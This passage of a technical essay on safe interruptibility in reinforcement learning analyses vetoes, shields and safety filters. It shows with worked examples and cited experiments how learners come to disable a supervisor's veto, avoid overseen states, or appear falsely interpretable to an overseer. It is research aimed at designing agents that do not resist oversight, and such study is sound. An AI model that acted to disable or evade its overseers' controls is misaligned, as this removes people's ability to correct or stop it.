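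Repeatedly letting a forbidden action through is tolerable if the veto protects a robot's paintwork, but not if a single execution would be a catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a car cannot compensate for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards, and that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. The 2016 theorem for Q-learning makes this assumption explicit by requiring every state to be reachable from every other.

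The definition of safe interruptibility would not reflect the damage either, because it compares the agent with an optimal agent that continues from the same history. Plaut and colleagues observe that under such comparisons, an agent counts as successful even after an irreparable error, since nothing it does afterward can make a difference.

### A veto that never fails

Many designers therefore set $\theta$ to 1. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) identified 47 works whose methods guarantee safety both during and after training, so that the agent executes only actions that a verifier has approved. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices at every training step.

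With a perfect veto in the small task, X never takes effect in $s$, so the learner never updates X's entry from its initial value. If that value is 0, the best entry in the room is Y's 0.6, so the agent values L at 0.6. In the unsupervised copy of the room, X does take effect, so the agent correctly values D at 0.8. It therefore chooses D and disables the veto.

Q-learning's target has not changed, but the table does not record that X earns 1 in $s$. The result is as bad for the supervisor as if the agent had learned to resist. Removing D would not solve the problem, because the agent would then choose R for 0.7 and stay out of the room.

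Now suppose every entry starts at 2. The agent corrects the values it can test, but the entry for X in $s$ stays at 2, so L looks worth 2 as well. The agent enters the room, proposes X, gets N, earns nothing, and repeats this forever. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a similar practical problem, where a robot may get stuck and never finish its task if a shield corrects actions the robot has already chosen.

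The agent that starts at 2 behaves as safe interruptibility requires, because entering the room and taking X would be best if the supervisor withdrew the veto. But the agent is right only by luck, since it would behave identically under the veto if X were really worth −100. Its choice depends on the starting value, which its experience can never correct. The agent enters the room if that value is above 0.8 and disables the veto if it is below 0.8.

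Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn behind a shield. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player tries to collect apples and avoid collisions. The shield blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of a collision. One type of agent earned rewards for cutting off its opponent, which meant taking risks. The researchers then compared policies with and without the shield:

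| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a penalty for each blocked move, 1% risk threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a penalty for each blocked move, 50% risk threshold | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained with the shield did almost as well as the other agent while the shield was on, but much worse once it was off. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent that never makes an unsafe move never receives the penalty for it, so the move may look like a safe alternative. Their agent estimated values with a neural network, which extrapolates to untried moves instead of keeping a fixed starting value, but it too lacked experience of making unsafe moves. The test is close to the definition of safe interruptibility because it measures performance after overrides stop.

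A shield can nevertheless help an agent find useful experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that began training with a shield still performed better after its removal than agents that had never had one, because the shield had helped them find a rare reward early on. One version gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0, which considerably reduced safety violations compared with unshielded training but did not eliminate them. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule instead raises the probability of interruption over time. Phasing out the shield postpones the dangerous trials until the agent is more competent, but the agent still has to make them to learn those actions' values from experience.

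Some designers deal with overestimated values for untested actions by leaving blocked actions out of the backup. Krasowski and colleagues describe a form of Q-learning whose maximum covers only the permitted actions in the next state. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) likewise restricts a table-based Q-learner to permitted actions, to stop optimistic values from spreading through actions the agent cannot take.

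In room $s$, this change removes the false value of 2 but creates another problem. The best permitted action is Y, so the target for L becomes 0.6 and the agent chooses D. Restricting the maximum puts the override rule back into the Bellman equation, so Proposition 2 no longer applies.

Other convergence proofs for shielded agents also concern the task with the shield in place. *RECREG* (2026) assigns blocked actions a value of 0 and proves that Q-learning converges to the optimum under that rule. The proof still requires the learner to visit every state–action pair infinitely often. In the argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the learner has access to the shield's state, so it can take the shield into account when choosing actions. Learning to work with a shield is not safe interruptibility, though it is sensible if the shield is permanent and the agent cannot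 disable it.

### Where the missing experience could come from

The supervised agent doesn't have to execute X itself. Q-learning can update the entry for X from any source whose rewards and next states follow the same distribution as the real ones. But some source has to provide information about X. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, an agent cannot tell which is which before trying them.

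A simulator lets the agent try X harmlessly. But the simulator must reproduce the consequences of an action that nobody wants to test in reality, so its designers may have little data to check it against. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that differences between simulation and reality can lead to safety violations after deployment.

The shield's own model predicts which actions are dangerous, but it may not be a suitable simulator. Krasowski and colleagues explain that such a model may deliberately overestimate the range of possible outcomes, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. The model Könighofer and colleagues use for their shield leaves out rewards, because the safety calculation doesn't need them. A model like this can show that X is unsafe, but it doesn't provide the reward of 1 that is missing from the Q-table.

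Records from human operators or from earlier, unsupervised agents may also contain X, but records made under a perfect veto cannot. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the agent learns a model of its environment from a fixed set of earlier trajectories, then tries actions in the model instead of the real environment. According to the paper, training such models typically takes vast amounts of data and substantial computing power.

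Q-learning could make infinitely many updates by replaying a finite record forever, but its table would converge to the optimum for the frequencies in that record. If X succeeded in all ten recorded attempts, Q-learning could never learn from replay that X fails once in every 50. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a method that keeps collecting data and adapting its shield. The agent has to explore beyond the actions the current shield allows, which sacrifices some safety.

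A learned model can also generalise from one situation to another. In the small task, the agent could learn from the unsupervised copy that X earns 1 and apply this to $s$. L would then be worth 1, and the agent would return to the supervised room. But this works only because the two rooms are alike, and the agent would have to disable the veto at least once to collect the data. A supervisor could remove that need by allowing X in a separate test environment.

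If the model generalises wrongly, an agent that relies on it may cause the accident that the veto was meant to prevent. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, warn that inaccurate models can lead to catastrophic failures, and their method switches between planning with the model and following a policy directly. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model to help robots avoid violations in the real world. It also learns from data what counts as safe, so it depends on that data covering the relevant dangers.

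A shield built from a learned model also needs a rule for actions it has no data on. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) proposes classing them as unsafe in the final shield, after training. Doing so during training would stop the agent from exploring. The shield may therefore give the least protection when the agent first tries an unfamiliar action.

Designers could instead write a value for X into the table. In the small task, any value above 0.8 would make the agent enter the room, but the designers would need to know that X is worth that much. In the Snake experiment, the shields with penalties lowered the values of blocked moves by giving the learner a reward of −100 for each one, although the agent had not executed it. This recovered less than half of the wins lost through shielded training (see the table of results). In room $s$, such a penalty would leave Y as the best action,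 so L would be worth 0.6 and the agent would disable the veto.

A low value for X does no harm if X really is a bad action. Suppose X gave a reward of −100 in both rooms. Without a veto, L followed by Y would be worth 0.6, D followed by Y 0.4, and R 0.7, so R would be the best choice. An agent whose entry for X in $s$ was stuck at 0 would also choose R, so the perfect veto would not have distorted its behaviour. The distortion arises when the reward function gives X a high reward and the supervisor still forbids it. A veto is most useful in this case, because the agent will not learn to avoid X from rewards alone.

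Plaut and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent does not have to learn the value of a forbidden action. In an unfamiliar state, it asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent assumes that the mentor's advice remains almost as good in similar states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the proportion of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero, even when some errors are irreversible.

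The number of requests for help can still be large. If describing a state takes $n$ numbers, the bound on requests over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests for $n = 1$ and about 530,000 for $n = 10$.

In the small task, an agent that learned this way would enter room $s$ and choose Y if its mentor did. It would neither execute X nor avoid supervision. But it would also keep choosing Y if the supervisor withdrew the veto, so it would not be safely interruptible. Plaut and colleagues mention a result by Kosoy (2019) that lets an agent outperform an imperfect mentor and approach optimal reward. That result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and to have some chance of taking the optimal one. If X is optimal under the reward function but too dangerous for anyone to execute, the mentor cannot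 meet both conditions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) does not use a mentor. Its agent chooses between doing nothing and following a baseline policy, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. This requires the agent to recognise when an input is too unfamiliar to be safe. The proof covers a simpler setting than an MDP, in which actions do not affect later choices. An agent that always abstained from X because the input was too unfamiliar would avoid the catastrophe, but it would never learn the value of X that Q-learning needs in room $s$.

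## Which action the learner records

Q-learning can learn the wrong value for X even if the supervisor lets X through often enough. When the agent proposes X in room $s$ and the supervisor vetoes it, N takes effect instead, and the learner has to credit the resulting reward to either X or N. This choice can decide whether the agent is safely interruptible, even with the same algorithm and the same veto.

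### One veto, two records

In the small task with $\theta = 0.9$, a learner that records executed actions keeps the entry for X at 1, so the agent keeps entering the room.

If the learner records the proposed action, the entry for X becomes an average over proposals that got through and proposals that didn't:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$$

Y is now the best action in the room, so L is worth 0.6. D is still worth 0.8, because nobody vetoes X in the unsupervised copy. The agent therefore accepts a loss of 0.2 to disable the veto.

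A weaker veto does less damage. When the learner records proposed actions, the entry for X is $1 - \theta$, so D overtakes L only once $\theta$ exceeds 0.2. But the definition of safe interruptibility requires $\theta$ to rise to 1, so $\theta$ will pass 0.2 however low it starts.

The error can also outlast the veto. Suppose the supervisor withdraws the veto after the agent has proposed X 1,000 times in $s$ and 100 of those proposals have got through. With learning rates of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, the entry is the plain average of all the recorded rewards. X would have to succeed another 3,500 times before its entry reached 0.8, but an agent that prefers D enters $s$ only when it explores. A constant learning rate would shorten the recovery, but the agent would still have to enter the room to correct the entry.

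### The override becomes part of the environment

Q-learning doesn't miscalculate when it records proposals. It solves a different problem. Let $F(b \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $b$ takes effect when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. For a learner that sees only its own proposals, the average reward and the distribution of the next state are

$$R_F(s,a) = \sum_b F(b \mid s,a)\,R(s,b), \qquad P_F(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b F(b \mid s,a)\,P_S(s' \mid s,b).$$

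Under the veto, $F(\text{X} \mid s,\text{X}) = 0.1$ and $F(\text{N} \mid s,\text{X}) = 0.9$, which gives the value of 0.1 for X. Q-learning then converges to the solution of

$$Q(s,a) = R_F(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_F(s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The supervisor's rule does not appear in the Bellman equation when the learner records executed actions. If the learner instead records the action it chose, the rule enters the equation through $F$, as if the room itself made X fail nine times in ten. Disabling the veto is the best policy in that environment, so more training only reinforces it.

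Recording proposals also breaks El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition that, given the current table, the state and the executed action, the next table must not depend on $\theta$. Suppose N takes effect in $s$. A learner that records executed actions always updates the entry for N. A learner that records proposals updates the entry for N if the agent proposed N, or the entry for X if the supervisor vetoed X, and the probability of each depends on $\theta$.

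Recording proposals makes coverage easy. An agent that picks one of three actions at random 10% of the time proposes X at least once in 30 visits on average, however strict the veto is. Each proposal updates the entry for X, so no entry stays at its starting value, even if the veto never fails. The learner gets an accurate table, but it describes the task with the supervisor included.

In practice, a programmer may choose this format without noticing. If the filter sits inside the code for the environment, the learner sends an action, receives a reward and stores the action it sent. To record the executed action, the environment has to report it back. (Deleting the vetoed step would also protect the entry for X, though with problems of its own.)

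### Four formats

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways to record a step on which a safety check changed the agent's proposed action. The learner can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed safe action, or both the penalised proposal and the safe action. If a mask instead removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is only one action to record.

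For Q-learning in the small task, with $\theta = 0.9$ and a penalty of 1 for each vetoed proposal, the formats give these values:

| Record after a veto | X in $s$ | Y in $s$ | L | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X with a reward of 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | D |
| X with a penalty of 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | D |
| N with a reward of 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | L |
| X with a penalty of 1, and N with a reward of 0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | D |

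Recording the executed action alone is the only option that preserves safe interruptibility. If the learner also records the action it chose, the extra record lowers the entry for X every time the supervisor interrupts.

The penalty makes no difference to the agent's choices here, because Y already sets the value of the room. It can matter when the veto is weaker. At $\theta = 0.1$, an unpenalised proposal of X is worth 0.9, so the agent keeps choosing L. A penalty of 2 lowers that value to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$, and the agent switches to D. The penalty meant to discourage X has then given the agent a reason to disable the veto. If Y earned 0.9 instead of 0.6, the agent would still enter the room and propose Y, which is local adaptation. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on whether the room contains a permitted action good enough to keep the agent there.

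In experiments that included balancing an inverted pendulum, Krasowski and colleagues found that agents performed better in training when they were penalized each time the safety check stepped in. This is a good reason to use a penalty if the safety check is permanent, but it doesn't bear on safe interruptibility, which concerns what the agent would do without the check. Also, the safety check on a pendulum mostly rules out actions that would make the pole fall, so the penalty and the task's reward tend to discourage the same actions, whereas in room $s$ they conflict.

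Alshiekh and colleagues had already discussed this choice in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. When their shield corrects an action, the learner can assign the rejected proposal either a punishment or the reward that the safe replacement earned. They note that in the second case, the agent's best policy may still include unsafe proposals, so the shield has to stay on after training. With the same rule, if the supervisor of room $s$ replaced X with Y instead of N, proposing X at $\theta = 0.9$ would bring $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$ on average. This is slightly more than the 0.6 from proposing Y, so the agent would have no reason to stop proposing X.

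Recording the executed action works for Q-learning because Q-learning can learn from actions that somebody else chose. It isn't enough for on-policy learners. Standard Sarsa already records the executed action, and in the small task this gives the correct value of 1 for X in $s$. But its backup for L uses the value of the next executed action, which is N nine times in ten if the agent always proposes X. Sarsa then values L at only about 0.1, so the agent chooses D. Interruptions therefore still distort the value of entering the room, even though the values inside it are correct. Safe Sarsa needs to record the executed action and also use the agent's own policy in the backup.

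Many on-policy methods have no table of action values to protect. They directly raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected and lower it for those that turn out worse, assuming that the policy itself drew the recorded actions. Suppose a policy proposes X 98% of the time and Y and N 1% each. Under the veto, N takes effect on about 89% of visits. A learner that recorded N without correction would treat it as the policy's usual choice, which would bias the update. It is therefore natural for such a learner to record the proposed action, with or without a penalty. The update is then valid, but it improves the policy for the task that includes the veto.

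### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested the penalised proposal with a human supervisor. They aimed to train an agent without a single catastrophe, which they defined as an action the supervisor finds unacceptable even at the start of training. The supervisor watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the supervisor sent a safe action to the game and replaced the reward with a penalty for the action the agent had chosen.

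Nobody could watch all of the training, so the researchers also stored each state and proposed action with a label for whether the human had blocked the action. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on these labels to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker took over after about four and a half hours. Training then ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the Blocker never stopped overseeing the agent.

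Each of the three games had its own catastrophe and its own replacement rule:

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The agent's action went ahead without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again |

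The researchers picked catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment. In Pong, for instance, the catastrophe was moving to the bottom of the screen, which the game's ordinary reward gives the agent no reason to avoid.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed because the agent found dangerous situations that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous.

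Saunders and colleagues point out that frequently blocking and replacing actions in effect changes the game's transition function. This happens because the learner records the action it proposed, which makes the override part of the environment. They worried that this might make the games harder to learn but saw no sign of it. The blocked agents improved faster and earned much more reward than a comparison group that received penalties without being blocked.

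In the comparison group, a human blocked the agents' catastrophes at first, but afterwards the agents only received a penalty for causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

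In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, which the researchers traced to forgetting. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. With learning on, the probability that the network gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A neural network that rarely makes a mistake rarely receives the penalty for it, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. A table avoids this problem because each entry changes only when the learner updates that entry.

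The human time was short only because the agent made so many mistakes early on. Saunders and colleagues calculate the cost as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this came to $0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days. Penalties therefore make the supervisor's training data scarcer, because they teach the agent to stop producing it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the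 researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

Space Invaders also gave a small example of an agent avoiding the place where a human had overruled it. The agent started each episode on the left of the screen. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers needed examples of it shooting at those two barriers and estimated that waiting for them would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

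This resembles the choice of R in the small task, but it is weak evidence about vetoes in general. The agent was penalized as well as blocked, and the experiment did not include agents that were only blocked. The agent also did not need to understand that a person was watching, because an ordinary hazard under the barriers would have had the same effect.

Saunders and colleagues wanted their agent to learn that some actions are unacceptable, which the game's score did not indicate. They were not trying to build a safely interruptible agent, and an agent that learned nothing from being blocked would have been a failure for them. Their scheme works with both Q-learning and on-policy methods, and their Space Invaders agent used a deep version of Q-learning. Under the penalised record, that agent was no more indifferent to overrides than an on-policy agent would have been.

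### What the policy does without its filter

Robotics researchers face the same choice of record with continuous actions, such as speeds. A safety filter there usually changes the proposed action as little as it can. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a filter based on a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive wherever the robot is safe. If $v$ is the robot's velocity, the filter enforces

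$$\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h,$$

which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. For example, suppose $h$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. A robot half a metre away may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 2 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5.

They combined the filter with a penalty that depends on the proposed velocity. One part of the penalty measures how far the proposed velocity exceeds the limit, and the other grows with the distance between the proposed and filtered velocities. The policy therefore receives a signal about the action it proposed, although the robot never takes that action. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities directly.

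In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The researchers trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 random environments. They tested the two versions that had trained with the filter both with and without it:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
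| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone performed worse than an agent trained without one. The likely reason, as in the Snake experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, is that the agent had no collisions to learn from, since it could steer at an obstacle and the filter would turn it aside. This agent fails the standard of safe interruptibility, but the failure doesn't show while the filter is on, because its success rate is then almost equal to that of the agent trained with the penalty.

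Most of the recovery appears to come from the penalty. When tested without a filter, agents trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as those trained with both the penalty and the filter, and a difference of 0.8 percentage points in 1,000 trials could easily be chance. The filter prevented collisions during training. It may also have made the policy more robust, because when random disturbances were added to the movement, agents trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of tests without the filter, against 87.6% for those trained with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both and ran it without a filter around obstacles and up stairs.

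The penalty helped much less in the Snake experiment, where it recovered under half of the lost wins. The penalties differed in size and form, so the two results are hard to compare exactly. The tasks also differ in whether the penalty agrees with the reward function. When the filter corrects a robot about to hit a wall, the reward function would have penalized the collision too. In Snake, a risky move could earn a reward for cutting off the opponent. Penalizing every blocked move discourages these moves along with the rest, just as a penalty for X in the small task hides the fact that X earns 1.

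Several recent methods avoid the problem of removing the filter by keeping it in place permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn a two-player game with a filter that looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. The policy learns from the consequences of each correction and develops strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The paper calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* (2026) likewise trains its task policy to maximise return with the filter in place, so that the policy adapts to interventions. Its reward has no safety term.

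*FAITH* also trains different parts of the system on different data. The task policy learns on-policy from fresh experience, while the filter and the component that estimates danger learn off-policy from stored experience, which includes unsafe transitions from earlier in training. The stored experience matters because a task policy that has adapted to the filter stops visiting the dangerous situations the filter must recognise. The 110 days that Saunders and colleagues calculated for an agent that already avoids catastrophes reflect the same scarcity of dangerous examples.

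*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training behind a safety filter need not prevent an agent from reaching the best policy that respects the safety limits. The proof addresses a common belief that filtering during training limits how good a policy can become. The paper also cites earlier reports that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions.

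That optimum differs from the one in the definition of safe interruptibility. Suppose the veto in room $s$ never fails and the agent cannot disable it. The best constrained policy is then to choose R for 0.7, because L followed by Y yields only 0.6. An agent that learns this policy loses nothing while the veto lasts. If the supervisor withdraws the veto, the agent loses 0.3 in every episode in which it still chooses R.

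## How agents learn to prefer states where overrides are unlikely

Standard Sarsa can learn the right value for a vetoed action and still learn to avoid the room where the veto applies. This happens because an expected override reduces expected reward, and the backup carries that reduction into the values of the choices that lead to the room.

### How the loss travels backwards

Suppose a Sarsa learner in the small task records executed actions, and $\theta$ is 0.5. In room $s$ it learns the correct values and proposes X, which takes effect on half of its visits. After each visit the learner also updates L, the action that brought it into the room, using the value of whichever action took effect there. Half of these targets are 1 and half are 0, so the entry for L settles at 0.5. For any $\theta$,

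$$Q(\text{start}, \text{L}) = (1-\theta) \times 1 + \theta \times 0 = 1 - \theta.$$

D is worth 0.8 whatever $\theta$ is, so the agent disables the veto once $\theta$ exceeds 0.2. If D were unavailable, it would switch to R once $\theta$ exceeded 0.3.

The same update works over longer distances. Suppose L and D each lead into a corridor, with the rooms at the far end. The entry for the last step before $s$ falls first, then the entry for the step before that, and so on back to the start, with discounting shrinking the loss at each step. If X's reward arrives $k$ steps after the first choice and $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing D reduces reward by 0.2 immediately and avoids a discounted loss of $0.9^k\,\theta$. At $\theta = 0.9$, the avoided loss is larger than 0.2 for any $k$ up to 14, so the agent would disable a veto as many as 14 steps before reaching it.

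A one-step learner needs many visits to pass a loss back through many steps. In the off-switch task, an interruption lasts until the episode ends. With learning rates of $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$, agents were extremely slow to learn the loss from a permanent interruption and pass it back to earlier steps, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1 instead. An agent that looks indifferent to overrides after a short training run may not yet have learned the loss they cause.

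### State incentives and policy incentives

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learning algorithm may favour policies that get around overrides. An algorithm with an adversarial state incentive prefers policies that lead to states where overrides are less restrictive, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. One with an adversarial policy incentive prefers policies that weaken the override at the moment it would apply.

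Local adaptation, such as proposing Y in $s$, is a mild result of a policy incentive. Langlois and Everitt also give a more worrying example, in which training shapes a policy's internal structure so that it falsely appears interpretable to an overseer. Neither incentive requires hostility towards the supervisor, despite the word "adversarial".

They identify these incentives with influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the small task, let $P_A$ be the override rule, $\Pi$ the policy, $A_0$ the action executed at the start, $S_1$ the room the agent enters, $A_1$ the action executed there, and $R_1$ the resulting reward. An arrow from $P_A$ to $\Pi$ means that training under a different override rule may produce a different policy, even if the learner doesn't observe the rule.

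An algorithm has a reason to respond to the override rule only if two paths lead from $P_A$ to the same reward. The control path goes through the policy, and the information path bypasses it. The place where they meet determines the incentive:

| Incentive | Control path | Information path | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $P_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to R_1$ | $P_A \to A_1 \to R_1$ | At $A_1$, after the control path has passed through a state |
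| Policy | $P_A \to \Pi \to A_1 \to R_1$ | $P_A \to A_1 \to R_1$ | At $A_1$, before the control path has passed through any state |

In the small task, the agent acts on the state incentive when it chooses D or R at the start because of what the supervisor would do in $s$. It acts on the policy incentive when it enters $s$ and proposes Y because the supervisor would block X.

The paths show that an incentive is possible, but it may be too weak to change behaviour. At $\theta = 0.1$, for example, Sarsa values L at 0.9 and keeps entering the room, even though the diagram allows a state incentive.

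The diagram can also mislead if it leaves out a dependence between its parts. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a proposed recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks. The diagram shows no incentive for the system to change the user's opinions. But if the designers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would also change the predictions, and training would adapt the system to that change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the rules governing everything except the agent's decisions don't depend on other rules in the system.

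A fixed veto meets this condition, but a filter trained on the agent's own proposals, like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, might not meet it, because the agent's policy affects which examples the filter learns from.

### Two versions of Sarsa

In an ordinary MDP, the next action that Sarsa uses in its backup is both the one its policy selects and the one that takes effect. Overrides separate the two, so Langlois and Everitt define two versions of the algorithm. Both use the target $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, but they draw $a'$ differently:

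$$\text{virtual Sarsa: } a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'), \qquad \text{empirical Sarsa: } a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s').$$

Virtual Sarsa is essentially the Safe Sarsa of Orseau and Armstrong. Empirical Sarsa is the standard algorithm, which uses the executed action.

The override rule doesn't appear in virtual Sarsa's target, so its entries describe what the policy would earn without supervision. If the policy also picks the action with the highest entry in every state, the policy improvement theorem implies that it is optimal. Langlois and Everitt use this to prove that virtual Sarsa converges to $Q^*$ if exploration fades and every action still takes effect infinitely often in every state. The diagram of the problem virtual Sarsa solves has no arrows from $P_A$ to the executed actions, so there is no information path and neither incentive can arise.

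While the agent is still exploring, virtual Sarsa's values are slightly too low. If the agent picks one of the three actions at random 10% of the time, it proposes X in about 93% of visits, and the supervised room and its copy each have a value of about 0.95 instead of 1. But exploration lowers both values equally, so it gives the agent no reason to choose D.

Empirical Sarsa's entries are also accurate, but for a different policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they equal the values of the executed policy, which includes overrides. Entering $s$ and proposing X does bring $1 - \theta$ on average. The agent makes its mistake when it uses the entries to choose an action. The entry for X gives the value of X if it takes effect, but the agent picks the highest entry as though that action were certain to take effect. It therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores them at the current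 one.

This gives empirical Sarsa a state incentive but no policy incentive. In the diagram for its current step, the policy controls only $A_0$ and $P_A$ affects only later actions, so the control path and the path from $P_A$ can meet only after the control path has passed through a state. At $\theta = 0.9$, the agent chooses D to disable the veto. If exploration takes it into $s$ anyway, it proposes X and gets N nine times in ten, although Y would reliably earn 0.6.

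Ignoring the current override can make the agent avoid a room that would have been worth entering. Suppose D didn't exist, R gave a reward of 0.5, and $\theta$ was 0.6. Empirical Sarsa would value L at 0.4, as if the agent would propose X in the room, and would therefore choose R. But entering the room and proposing Y would have given a reward of 0.6 without an override.

These results are further evidence against Leike and colleagues' explanation that on-policy learners respond to overrides and off-policy learners don't. Langlois and Everitt class virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies as on-policy, but virtual Sarsa has neither incentive, empirical Sarsa has only a state incentive, and evolution strategies have both.

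Q-learning contradicts the old explanation even if "on-policy" is reserved for learners that evaluate the executed policy, a definition that excludes Virtual Sarsa. Q-learning also learns to disable the veto if it records proposed actions. A designer therefore needs to check both the action that the learner records and the next action in its target.

### When empirical Sarsa cannot settle

Langlois and Everitt prove that, with coverage and fading exploration, empirical Sarsa converges if some policy is the best choice according to the values it produces under overrides. Such a policy doesn't always exist, and without one the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

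In their counterexample, the agent makes choices in only one state, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the agent does later. Action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor intervenes only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1, and then substitutes action 2.

Suppose the agent chooses action 3 with probability $p$ below 1, and otherwise chooses action 1. The value $q$ of executing action 3 satisfies

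$$q = 1 + 0.9\,\bigl[(1-p) \times 2 + p\,q\bigr].$$

This gives 2.8 when $p = 0$ and more as $p$ rises, so action 3 always looks better than action 1 and the agent should choose it every time. But the supervisor would then substitute action 2 at the next step, and $q$ would drop to $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$. Action 1 would now look better, so the agent should switch back, which removes the override and makes action 3 attractive again.

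A supervisor who reacts only to certainty is artificial, but an ordinary veto can cause similar trouble if the vetoed action leads back to the same state. Suppose that in $s$, X earns 0.3 and keeps the agent there, Y earns 1 and ends the episode, and N earns nothing and ends it, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.5$. If the agent's policy proposes Y, executing X once is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$, which is more than Y is worth. If its policy proposes X, the value of X falls to about 0.55, and Y is better. A suitable random mixture of X and Y would make the two values equal, but an agent that always picks the action with the highest value would keep switching between them. Q-learning avoids this problem because its Bellman equation has a solution whatever the override rule is.

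### A supervisor that simulates the agent first

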